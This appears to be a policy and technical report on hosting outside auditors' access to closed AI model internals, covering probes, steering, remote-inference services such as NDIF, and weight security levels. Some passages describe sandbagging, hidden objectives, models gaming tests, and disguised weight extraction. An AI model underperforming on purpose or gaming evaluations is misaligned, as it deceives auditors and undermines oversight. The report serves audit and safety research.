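# Who should host outside access to the internals of closed AI models: the developer, a government institute or a neutral facility

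## What access to a model's internals means, and who can host it

An AI model is made up of learned numbers called weights, which its developer can publish or keep secret. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep them secret. People outside the company use these closed-weight models through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which takes in text and sends text back. That is enough for much safety testing, but some tests need the numbers that the model computes between the question and the answer. An outside auditor can get those numbers only if someone runs the model on the auditor's behalf. The host, meaning whoever operates the machines, could be the developer, a government institute with its own copy of the weights, or a neutral facility that serves many users.

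### Weights, activations, gradients and steering

A language model converts input text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the products and feeds the result to the next layer. Training fixes the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from one input to the next.

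Ignoring the simple function that real networks apply to the sum, a unit with inputs 3 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −1 has an activation of 3 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0.5. A gradient is the rate at which a chosen result changes when one of the numbers behind it changes. The gradient of the activation with respect to the first weight is 3, because that weight multiplies an input of 3. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.51 therefore raises the activation from 0.5 to 0.53. Developers use gradients of an error measure to train the model. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, because they indicate which changes to a prompt are most likely to push it towards a harmful answer.

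Steering changes a model's activations while it is running. The researcher picks a layer, whose activations form a list *h* of perhaps several thousand numbers, and replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*. Here *v* is a list of the same length and α sets the strength of the change. The remaining layers then compute the answer from the altered numbers. A common way to find *v* is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest replies, and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the model's reply from *h*, without changing *h*.

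Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can find security holes in software, and the model solves 5 of 100 test problems. The model may never have learned the skill, or it may have the skill but give wrong answers when a prompt looks like a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. Further prompting may draw out a correct answer that proves the model has the skill, but wrong answers can't prove that it lacks it. With access to the internals, the auditor can also use a probe trained on activations from cases of known underperformance. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that such probes may help to spot sandbagging. The auditor can also steer the model and see whether the score jumps, or fine-tune it (train it a little further) on a few examples. A negative result from any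 of these methods is still weak evidence, since the probe or steering vector may have been poor.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access to internals improves lie detection on four open-weight language models. They trained probes to separate lies from honest replies and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the activations of one hidden layer, so access to one layer made up for having far less data. But the training lies all came from models instructed to deceive. On kinds of lies absent from the training set, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and all the data.

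Not every audit needs access to internals. When Goyal and colleagues estimated the gap between a small classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, more queries helped far more than deeper access. The gap is a difference between averages of outputs, so auditors can estimate it from outputs alone. They also describe an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data found a hidden objective that a team with only API access missed. Because the first team had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

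### Levels of access, and what outsiders get

Researchers sort access into three levels, with names from software testing. Black-box access means the auditor can send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as certain activations or the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the auditor all of the model's activations, gradients, weights and architecture, and the freedom to fine-tune the model.

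Definitions of grey-box and white-box access vary. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box. They limit white-box to full access to activations and gradients, and to fine-tuning in which the auditor also chooses the training objective. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the British defence think tank RUSI asks developers, evaluators and policymakers to agree on one set of definitions.

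The intermediate level of access that matters most for the choice of host is what Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call de facto white-box access. The auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison of techniques, this level permits every test of the model itself that full white-box access permits, including gradient-based attacks, interpretability work and fine-tuning. An auditor can therefore, at least in principle, do white-box work on a model that someone else holds, so who should hold it is a separate question.

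Outside evaluators of closed models usually get much less than this. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports and found that companies often restrict evaluators to black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning as well, and give them days when they would need weeks. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Some companies have allowed more in particular areas. OpenAI, for example, has let outsiders fine-tune models and see output probabilities. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed model. They used only public information, so they may have missed private arrangements.

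Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and that when a developer does grant more access, it uses a bespoke contract whose terms outsiders rarely see. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and the highest would let an auditor rule out material deception by the audited company. They judge that neither of the top two levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

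### Where the question of the host came from

The idea of a middle way between publishing a model and locking it up goes back to *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022). Users reach the model through an interface that limits what they can do with it and keeps them from copying it. Shevlane suggested that an outside researcher might upload an analysis tool, which the developer would run on the model before sending back the results. He also floated a central hub for models from many developers, similar to the software repository GitHub, with expert staff who would decide who may use which capabilities. The hub was mainly meant to help small developers and academic groups that could not afford to build the infrastructure themselves. Shevlane put less emphasis on its use as a check on large developers.

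Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined what access researchers need. They coded 66 AI safety papers by the kind of access each used and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, 14 used models from the researchers' own organisation and 9 used open models. None worked solely through an API. Several academics said they had dropped projects because they lacked access. The interviewees disagreed on whether a remote service could support interpretability work safely. One thought researchers could map some structures inside a model without seeing the actual numbers, while another expected any such service to reveal a lot about the architecture.

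Bucknall and Trager mainly recommended that developers build "research APIs" for trusted outsiders. The core features they listed were fuller information about the model, output probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. They did not include activations or gradients, although they predicted that access to internals could become essential if interpretability matures. They treated the developer as the default host, but added that an independent third party "may become desirable", either as an intermediary between developers and researchers or as a host for joint safety research. They did not define its remit, and warned that such a body could violate competition law or entrench the leading firms.

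Casper and colleagues made a fuller case for going beyond outputs the following year. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so black-box tests can find a failure but can't rule one out. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's opinions. With outputs only, an auditor can collect conversations with conservative and liberal users and look for differences. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's internals which kind of user is speaking. If no classifier can do this, the model has no basis for treating the two groups differently, which is much stronger evidence than transcripts that show no difference. The inference depends on how hard the auditor tried, since a better classifier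 might succeed.

Casper and colleagues proposed giving auditors either an API with de facto white-box access or a secure room at the developer's offices, backed by confidentiality duties like those that bind financial auditors. Under both arrangements, the weights would stay with the developer. Casper and colleagues recognised that some requests from auditors would reveal too much, and wanted a process for judging developers' objections, but did not say who would judge them.

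Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) advised policymakers to create an independently mediated access programme. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how different forms of access affect model theft as an open research question.

### Five roles, three arrangements

Any arrangement for hosting access has to fill five roles, which different bodies can take on. The owner has the legal rights in the weights and decides the terms on which anyone else may use them. The holder keeps a usable copy, so it can run or alter the model, and the copy could be stolen from it. The operator runs the machines, chooses which software and which version of the model to load, and by default can read the data that passes through. The experimenter designs the test and interprets the result. The payer pays for the computing.

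| Role | Developer hosting | Government hosting | Neutral facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the weights | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Holder of a copy | Developer | Developer and public institute | Developer and facility |
| Operator of the machines | Developer, or its cloud provider | Institute or national laboratory | Facility |
| Experimenter | Outside auditor | Institute's own staff, or researchers it admits | Researchers from many organisations |
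| Payer | Developer or auditor, by agreement | Public budget | Undecided: grants, user fees or contributions from developers |

The neutral column is the most speculative of the three. The closest existing example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs models for outside researchers, but these are open-weight models, so nobody has to trust the facility with a secret. Under government hosting, one body may hold the copy of the model, run the machines, design the tests and pay for them. This frees the audit from the developer's control, but academic and non-profit auditors are no better placed unless the institute lets them in.

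Developer hosting also takes more than one form, since the auditor may work remotely or as an embedded assessor on the company's own systems. Under any host, one organisation may hold the model while another operates the machines, most obviously when a developer rents its machines from a cloud company. Secure enclaves, processor modes that encrypt memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it, are meant to separate the two roles further.

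### Four measures for comparing hosts

Developers object to deeper access mainly because it could compromise the security of the weights. Each additional copy gives someone another chance to steal the model, and even a service that never releases the weights may return enough numbers for a user to reconstruct part of them.

An auditor's independence depends on who can narrow its questions, delay its work, withdraw its access or hold back its findings. A developer that hosts the access can do all of these things unless a contract or law prevents it. Hosting the access elsewhere removes some of these powers, but the developer can still refuse to supply a model.

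Auditors need to keep their queries secret, just as developers need to keep their weights secret. An operator who can read the test prompts learns what the auditor is looking for. If the operator is also the developer, it could train the next version of the model to pass those tests. Casper and colleagues identified this weakness in black-box audits, and deeper access alone does not fix it.

Outside researchers also face computing costs. One doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments through a commercial API become expensive when the results have to be statistically significant, unless the company donates credits. Donated credits cover the expense but make the auditor dependent on the company under audit. A facility with its own funding avoids that dependence, but it has to maintain machines large enough for the biggest models and persuade the models' owners to provide copies.

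## How an outside researcher's experiment runs on a hosted model

NDIF already does the basic job of a host. A researcher who has no copy of the model writes an experiment that reads or changes its activations, a server runs the experiment, and the researcher gets back the numbers they asked for. Anyone may download NDIF's open-weight models, but few researchers are able to do the same work alone. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, although much better open models existed by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that the engineering required is part of the reason. A model with 530 billion parameters (weights) fills about a terabyte of memory on GPUs,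 the chips that run most AI models, so a researcher has to spread it over several machines before any experiment can start.

### Writing the experiment

Researchers usually look inside a model with a hook, a function they attach to one part of the network. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build and run neural networks, calls that function each time the part runs. Hooks have to run where the model runs, but NNsight, the Python library for using NDIF, lets researchers write the same kind of experiment on a laptop. The sketch below simplifies an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues.

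```
model = LanguageModel("Llama-3.1-8B")    # names and sizes of the layers, no weights

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    block = model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
    block.input[last_token, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10    # overwrite three activations
    scores = model.output.save()                       # ask for this value back

print(most_likely_next_word(scores))
```

The experiment sets three activations in one layer to 10 and makes no other changes. This is enough to invert the meaning of the model's answer. For example, the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

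The first line downloads only an outline of the model, which lists its parts and their sizes, with placeholders for the weights. NNsight records the operations in the indented block before running any of them. When the code refers to an activation, NNsight returns a stand-in for the value and adds each operation on the stand-in to the record. Because the outline includes the sizes, NNsight can run the recorded steps on dummy values and catch many mistakes before the researcher sends anything. Without `remote=True`, the same code runs on the researcher's own machine, so they can test a method on a small model and then move it to a large one.

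Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the record an intervention graph. A model's computation is a graph in which operations pass values to one another. The intervention graph adds operations and connects them to the model's own with two kinds of link. A getter carries a value from the model to the experiment, and a setter carries a value from the experiment to the model. In the sketch, a setter writes the three tens and a getter collects the final scores. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a researcher who wants to use an activation from layer 20 to change layer 10 needs a second run.

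### From the laptop to the model and back

When the program leaves the indented block, NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF's web server, which puts it in the queue for the chosen model. The model's weights are already in GPU memory, split across several GPUs if the model is very large. In that case, the first GPU receives the graph and passes it to the others, and they all begin once every GPU has the whole graph.

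The GPUs then run the prompt through the model's layers, which researchers call a forward pass. When the pass reaches a point that the experiment reads or changes, the activations there may be split across different GPUs. NDIF gathers them, carries out the researcher's operations on the full set, splits the result again and lets the model continue, so later layers use the altered activations. The researcher's code therefore doesn't need to account for how the host has divided the model.

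NDIF deletes each of the experiment's intermediate values once no later step needs it, unless the researcher has marked it with `.save()`. At the end, the first GPU collects the saved values and puts them in a store, and the server notifies the researcher's machine, which downloads them into the waiting program. In the sketch, the download contains a score for each of the roughly 128,000 entries in the model's vocabulary, at every position in the prompt. Moving the last line inside the block and saving only the highest-scoring word would cut the download to a single number.

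Longer experiments work the same way. NNsight can bundle many runs into one request, so that a value from the first run feeds the second without passing through the researcher's laptop. It also handles gradients, and sample code from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues trains a small add-on to a 70-billion-parameter model this way. The server creates the add-on's weights, adjusts them over many runs and sends them to the researcher when training ends. This is most of what de facto white-box access requires, and the researcher never holds a copy of the model.

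### How users share one copy of the model

NDIF loads one copy of each model, which all users share. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the server handles one request at a time, running the forward pass with that user's graph attached. They planned to run several users' prompts through the model together, with each graph confined to its user's prompts, but had not yet built this.

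The main protection against interference is that a graph adds operations to the model for one run without changing the model. An experiment that changes weights uses a copy, so the next user gets the original. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a remote model. They consider it unsafe for several people to share a model this way, so every Garçon user needs a separate copy, at considerable cost.

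NNsight has since changed in a way that weakens this contrast. According to its current guide, the library no longer records operations one by one. It extracts the Python code inside the block, compiles it and runs it in a separate worker thread. If a shared server accepts code in that form, its operator has to stop the code from doing anything outside the experiment, which is harder than checking a graph made of known operations.

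Taking turns also limits speed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 simultaneous users of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on a single GPU. Each user sent a prompt of up to 24 tokens (words or parts of words) and asked for the output of one random layer. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times varied more. These were about the smallest requests a researcher could make. A user who trained a probe over thousands of prompts would hold up everyone behind them for much longer, unless the operator set quotas.

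### NDIF against one's own copy

To measure how a remote service affects speed, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a standard experiment called activation patching. The researcher runs two prompts, such as "The Louvre is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Colosseum, and copies an activation from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activation carried information about the city. The team ran a batch of 32 test sentences on models of different sizes, both using a copy of the model on a machine with four high-end GPUs (Nvidia H100s) and through NDIF.

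The table gives some of their times in seconds. The last column, calculated from the other four, gives the number of runs it takes for the researcher's own copy to make up for its loading time.

| Model | Own copy: loading | Own copy: one run | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: one run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 | about 4 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 | about 16 |
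| OPT, 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 | about 27 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 | about 8 |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 | about 114 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote execution saves time for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. The gain comes entirely from not having to load the model. Once a local copy is in memory, running it is faster than using NDIF at every size they tested, by 0.3 to 0.9 seconds per run. A researcher who needs to patch the 70-billion-parameter model only a few times saves most of a minute by using NDIF, but one who runs thousands of patches loses time.

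The half-second delay matters less than the comparison's assumption that the researcher has four H100s. Most of the academics NDIF serves do not, and without the service they could not run the experiment at all. The measurements also stop at 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how the service performs on the models that are hardest to run alone.

A second comparison, with a service called Petals, is more relevant to how a host should be designed. Petals spreads a model over many volunteers' machines. Its users can change activations only on their own computers, so the activations must be sent to the user and back during the run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set up private copies of NDIF and Petals on the same GPU, with a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The two were about equally fast at running the model, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it did the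 patching and scoring on the server and returned only the score.

### Why the computation has to go to the model

The Petals result would be more lopsided still for a larger model. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, has 126 layers, and each layer passes on a list of 16,384 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, one token produces

126 × 16,384 × 2 = 4,128,768 bytes,

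or about 4.1 megabytes. A million tokens, which is 2,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, produce about 4.1 terabytes. The weights themselves, at two bytes each, take up 0.81 terabytes. Recording the activations for this one dataset therefore takes about five times as much space as the whole model, and at 60 megabytes per second the download would last 19 hours. Even this leaves out gradients and the values that each layer computes on the way to its output.

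The owner of a closed model won't send it to an outside researcher, even though that would be cheaper, so the researcher's computation has to run where the model is hosted. Most experiments then need to return very little data. Suppose an auditor wants to train a probe on one layer, using only the last token of each of 10,000 prompts. The activations come to 328 megabytes, which take less than six seconds to download. If the server trains the probe, the auditor receives 16,384 weights and one constant, about 33 kilobytes.

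Researchers do not always work this way, as a pilot of a European version of NDIF showed. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025 at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. It used NDIF's public software on a server with eight GPUs of 48 gigabytes each. Of 29 applicants, the organisers chose 16 researchers from seven European countries and gave them free access. Most used two small models, GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and some used a 70-billion-parameter version.

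Participants waited up to 30 minutes for activations to download, probably because of their size. The 8-billion-parameter model produces 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers, so by the calculation above, a million tokens still come to 262 gigabytes. Some participants asked for ways to chain several steps on the server, such as picking the largest activations and then training a probe on them, which would have kept most of that data there. NNsight can do this in principle, but people used to having the data on their own machine have to learn to write the whole analysis in advance.

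eDIF also ran into more ordinary difficulties. The software could not place two models on one GPU, so the three models took up all eight GPUs, with GPT-2 holding a 48-gigabyte card although its weights need about a quarter of a gigabyte. Models split across several GPUs sometimes crashed. The organisers also tried the software on a university supercomputer, where jobs have fixed time limits. A service that has to keep a model loaded around the clock fits badly into such a system, and the supercomputer's security rules also forced them to rebuild parts of the software. Requests still rose to more than 700 on the busiest day, and every participant who gave feedback wanted to keep using the service, though Heithoff and colleagues note that few gave any. The pilot is good evidence that a small university can run such a host for public models within a few weeks. The organisers had no need to protect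 the models, which they downloaded from public repositories.

### Reading activations in a serving engine

NDIF is built for experiments. Companies that answer millions of requests instead run their models in serving engines, programs that process many users' prompts together as fast as possible. One of the most popular, vLLM, gives no access to activations, according to *vLLM Hook v0* (2026), which presents an add-on that provides it. The UK AI Security Institute has published another add-on, *vLLM-Lens* (2026), developed by Alan Cooney.

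vLLM puts tokens from many requests into the same forward pass, and the members of the group change from moment to moment. The difficulty is to know which rows of numbers belong to whom. vLLM-Lens reads the engine's own bookkeeping, which records where each request begins and ends within the group. If one user asks for steering, the add-on changes only that user's rows. If another asks for activations, it copies theirs into the computer's main memory, compresses them without loss and attaches them to the reply. A third user in the same group can simply chat with the model. This is the kind of sharing that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had left for later.

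The developers of *vLLM-Lens* tested it by generating 1,000 answers from a 30-billion-parameter model and collecting activations from one layer. It was 8 times as fast as the standard software from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, and about 11 times as fast as the version of NNsight that also runs on vLLM. Reading the activations slowed vLLM by only about 20%. The lead over NNsight may not last, since a development version of NNsight matched *vLLM-Lens* on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The developers warn that they ran the tests on the cluster for which they had tuned their tool.

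The size of model the tool can handle matters more for hosting. The tool's developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 test conversations on Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters. The job took less than four and a half minutes on four machines with four H100s each. They built the tool partly because some behaviour seems to appear only at this scale. They cite work that found signs of models noticing or gaming a test in Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, another very large open model, but not in smaller ones.

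In exchange for this speed, vLLM-Lens supports a narrower range of experiments. It reads and changes only the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its result. That is enough for most probes and steering, but an auditor who needs gradients or access to the parts inside a layer has to use a more flexible tool such as NNsight or extend vLLM-Lens by editing its code. Unlike NDIF, vLLM-Lens doesn't check outside users' identities or queue their jobs. It suits a body that already has the weights and its own GPUs, as in government hosting, and would also suit a developer that wanted to offer activations from the engine that serves its customers.

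### NDIF in 2026

NDIF is open and free to use, and is supported by a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA is the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois that supplies the machines. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation, or a collaborator with one, may use the publicly funded machines. Anyone may install the software on their own hardware, as eDIF did. People who don't write code can run some experiments in a browser.

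In spring 2026, NDIF's home page displayed four models: Llama-3.1-405B, the smaller language models gpt-oss-20B and GPT-J-6B, and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can also ask NDIF to load others. The page also gave a count of more than 100 universities and labs, but it was unclear from the page whether each had run experiments or had a looser connection to NDIF.

NDIF's hardware is modest for such a large community. In June 2026 NDIF listed one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four older A40 GPUs each. The H200s, at NCSA, have 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. The weights of Llama-3.1-405B take up 810 gigabytes, which leaves little room on that machine for another model of comparable size. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would not fit.

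NDIF lists no closed-weight models. It describes itself as a host for open models and names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as services that don't show users the internal computation. Its founders also had closed models in mind. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) described the publicly funded service as a pilot for later commercial or regulatory use. He imagined a network of providers, some with technical protection against theft of the weights and some that both sides could trust because they had no stake in the result. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the design while keeping their models secret, and urge them to do so. Nobody has yet shown this with a real closed model on NDIF.

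### What a facility for closed models would have to add

Several of NDIF's arrangements, including its control over who may use a model, work only because its models are public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues rely on NNsight having to download the model's outline from Hugging Face, where the model's owner can approve or refuse each person. A secret model has no public page there, so the facility would need its own accounts, identity checks and permissions for each auditor and model, and someone would have to decide who gets them. Heithoff and colleagues planned access tokens, user roles and quotas for eDIF, but mainly to share the GPUs fairly.

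The outline gives the number of layers, their widths and the names of their parts, all of which a company may regard as trade secrets. A facility could require auditors to sign confidentiality agreements before they receive the outline. The facility could also replace the details with general labels, so that an auditor asks for the activations "halfway through the model" without learning how many layers come before that point. General labels would make it harder to study individual parts of a layer, and NNsight could no longer check an experiment for errors on the auditor's laptop.

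A facility hosting closed models would have to stop users from copying the weights, a protection that NDIF has had no reason to build. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that users work with a copy of the parameters, by which they mean that nobody can damage the shared model. A user who can compute with that copy can presumably also save it, which does no harm if the weights are already public. A closed facility would have to refuse requests to save the weights, including requests that disguise them, for example by adding one to each weight.

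Since no filter will catch every disguised extraction, Bau proposed contracts that forbid it and a cap on the total data leaving the facility. If all users of Llama-3.1-405B shared a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who used the whole limit would need 810 days to download the weights at two bytes each. Bau thinks an attentive operator would notice the theft long before then. The 328 megabytes for the probe in the earlier example would fit within one day's limit. The full activations for a million tokens would take more than 11 years to download, so auditors would have to do nearly all their analysis on the server. Bau expects NNsight to make that possible for every legitimate purpose, but eDIF's half-hour downloads suggest that users would at least need some training and better tools.

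When analysis runs on the server, the facility runs outsiders' programs next to a secret model. It would have to prevent each program from opening a network connection or reading the files that contain the weights. It would also have to keep each auditor's prompts and results hidden from the others. NDIF prevents one user's experiment from changing another's answer, but that does not by itself keep their data confidential. The logs that operators use to find faults may also contain prompts that an auditor wants to keep secret.

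The facility would need much more hardware than NDIF has. Bau estimated that a trillion-parameter model takes several terabytes of GPU memory. NNsight handles models written in PyTorch, so a developer that uses something else would also have to convert its model and show that the converted version still behaves like the original. A developer that hosts the access itself can avoid the conversion by exposing the model's internals through the inference engine it already runs, as vLLM-Lens does for vLLM.

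## Who holds the weights, and how each host protects them

A government institute or neutral facility can host a closed model only if the developer gives it a copy of the weights. A developer that hosts outside access itself needs no extra copy, because it already runs the model on its own machines. How much this favours the developer depends on how well each host can protect the weights.

### What an extra copy adds

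A thief who obtains the weights avoids nearly all the cost of building the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), compares an estimated $78 million for training GPT-4 with less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running it. The thief can also run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and nobody can take the copy back.

In February 2023, Meta sent the weights of its language model LLaMA to outside researchers it had approved, and the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. RUSI attributes the leak to human and technical errors as well as weak protections. Meta had not restricted access to the underlying files, so any recipient could have leaked them.

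Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and the same chance at a second, separate site. The chance that they succeed at one or both sites is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%. If the chance at the second site is 10% because its security is weaker, the total rises to 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or about 12%. Extra security spending by the developer would then reduce the total only slightly, since even a perfectly secure developer would leave the 10% risk at the other site.

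A second site also means a second set of administrators, visitors, chips and software suppliers. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, eavesdropping equipment and armed break-ins. The list also includes additional, less secure copies, which RAND warns can defeat an otherwise comprehensive defence.

### The five security levels

RAND also sorted defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers they can probably stop. It based the levels largely on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at AI companies. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

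| Level | Attackers the site can probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multi-factor log-in |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An interface that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
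| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

At SL4, a site can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It must have few enough connections that staff can harden and inspect them thoroughly, often by hand. Purpose-built hardware handles all traffic with the outside. Guards keep phones and other devices away from the machines. The security team must be able to find unknown software flaws itself and have experience dealing with intelligence agencies. RAND also wants the organisation to vet its investors.

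SL5 goes further and cuts the network off from the outside world, except where the developer is serving the model to customers. The site makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. Engineers must not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even if that is the only way to repair a critical fault. Even people with approval to enter must not be able to carry large amounts of data out of the room. Auditors could not easily send experiments to such a site from a laptop, as NDIF's users do, and would probably have to travel there.

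RAND's experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no defence could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, the kind of protection Bau proposed for a shared service. Supporters considered these limits very effective and little burden on legitimate users, but opponents thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

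RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Security Level 5 (SL5). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out requirements for data centres, is only a first version. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author of the RAND study, proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

Developers do not publicly state which security level they have reached, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The speaker estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have begun on parts of SL4. If this one person's guess is right, an outside host that fully met SL3 would be about as hard to steal from as most developers, but the extra copy of the weights would still increase the total risk of theft.

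SL3 may also be too low for the models that auditors most need to examine. The security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the RAND report, points out that RAND recommends the top two levels for models with dangerous capabilities. A developer that keeps such a model at SL3 can't fairly reject an outside host for falling short of SL4, although it can object to a second site below the recommended level.

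### Letting outsiders into the developer's systems

When the developer hosts outside access, the number of copies of the weights stays the same, but more people get near them. RUSI studied what could go wrong by hearing from 39 experts, some from leading AI companies, in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and in individual consultations. Google supported the project. RUSI looked only at outside companies and independent researchers, so its findings don't cover government evaluators.

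The taskforce settled on seven kinds of risk. Outsiders might steal the model, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, tamper with it or get past its safety controls. Someone might also expose confidential information by accident, steal an auditor's log-in, or keep using access after the audit should have ended. RUSI then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. The table shows some of these ratings, with a dash where RUSI gave none.

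| What the auditor can do | Theft of the model | Tampering | Accidental exposure | Stolen log-ins | Access that outlasts the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | – | High | Medium | – |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Reach the machines that run the model | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |

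RUSI calls these ratings indicative and says that some of the threats are hypothetical. The high rating for theft in the second row also needs care, because RUSI puts reading activations and reading weights into one category. The danger it describes there is that someone copies the weights directly. An auditor with de facto white-box access can't do that, as long as the interface works as intended. The rating therefore makes the arrangement that developers are most likely to accept look riskier than it is. (What such an auditor could work out from the returned numbers is a separate problem.)

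Most of the remedies are ordinary computer security. RUSI recommends log-ins that expire automatically, hardware keys, a record of each session, and working environments from which nobody can export data. Contracts would oblige auditors to destroy data afterwards and report any breach. Developers would screen the auditor's staff and check the auditor's own security before granting access. That check matters because thieves could use an auditor's remote access to steal from the developer. In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an outside chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used the tokens to take the companies' data.

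RUSI makes the developer alone responsible for every technical remedy, and the developer and auditor jointly responsible for most of the others. This assumes the developer is the host. A government institute or neutral facility would have to take over the technical work, and RUSI doesn't discuss how. RUSI considers the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, but its list of remedies has no entry for tampering. The closest is confining fine-tuning to a sandbox, which RUSI lists as a defence against attempts to get past the safety controls.

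An assessor embedded in the company could also learn its training methods. Weights take up terabytes, so they are hard to carry away unnoticed, but an outsider can learn a valuable training method from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways such know-how can leak. An outside host reduces this risk because its users never enter the developer's offices. Some risk remains because the host needs the code that runs the model, and a thief might infer the model's architecture from the weights alone.

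### Closed models on government machines

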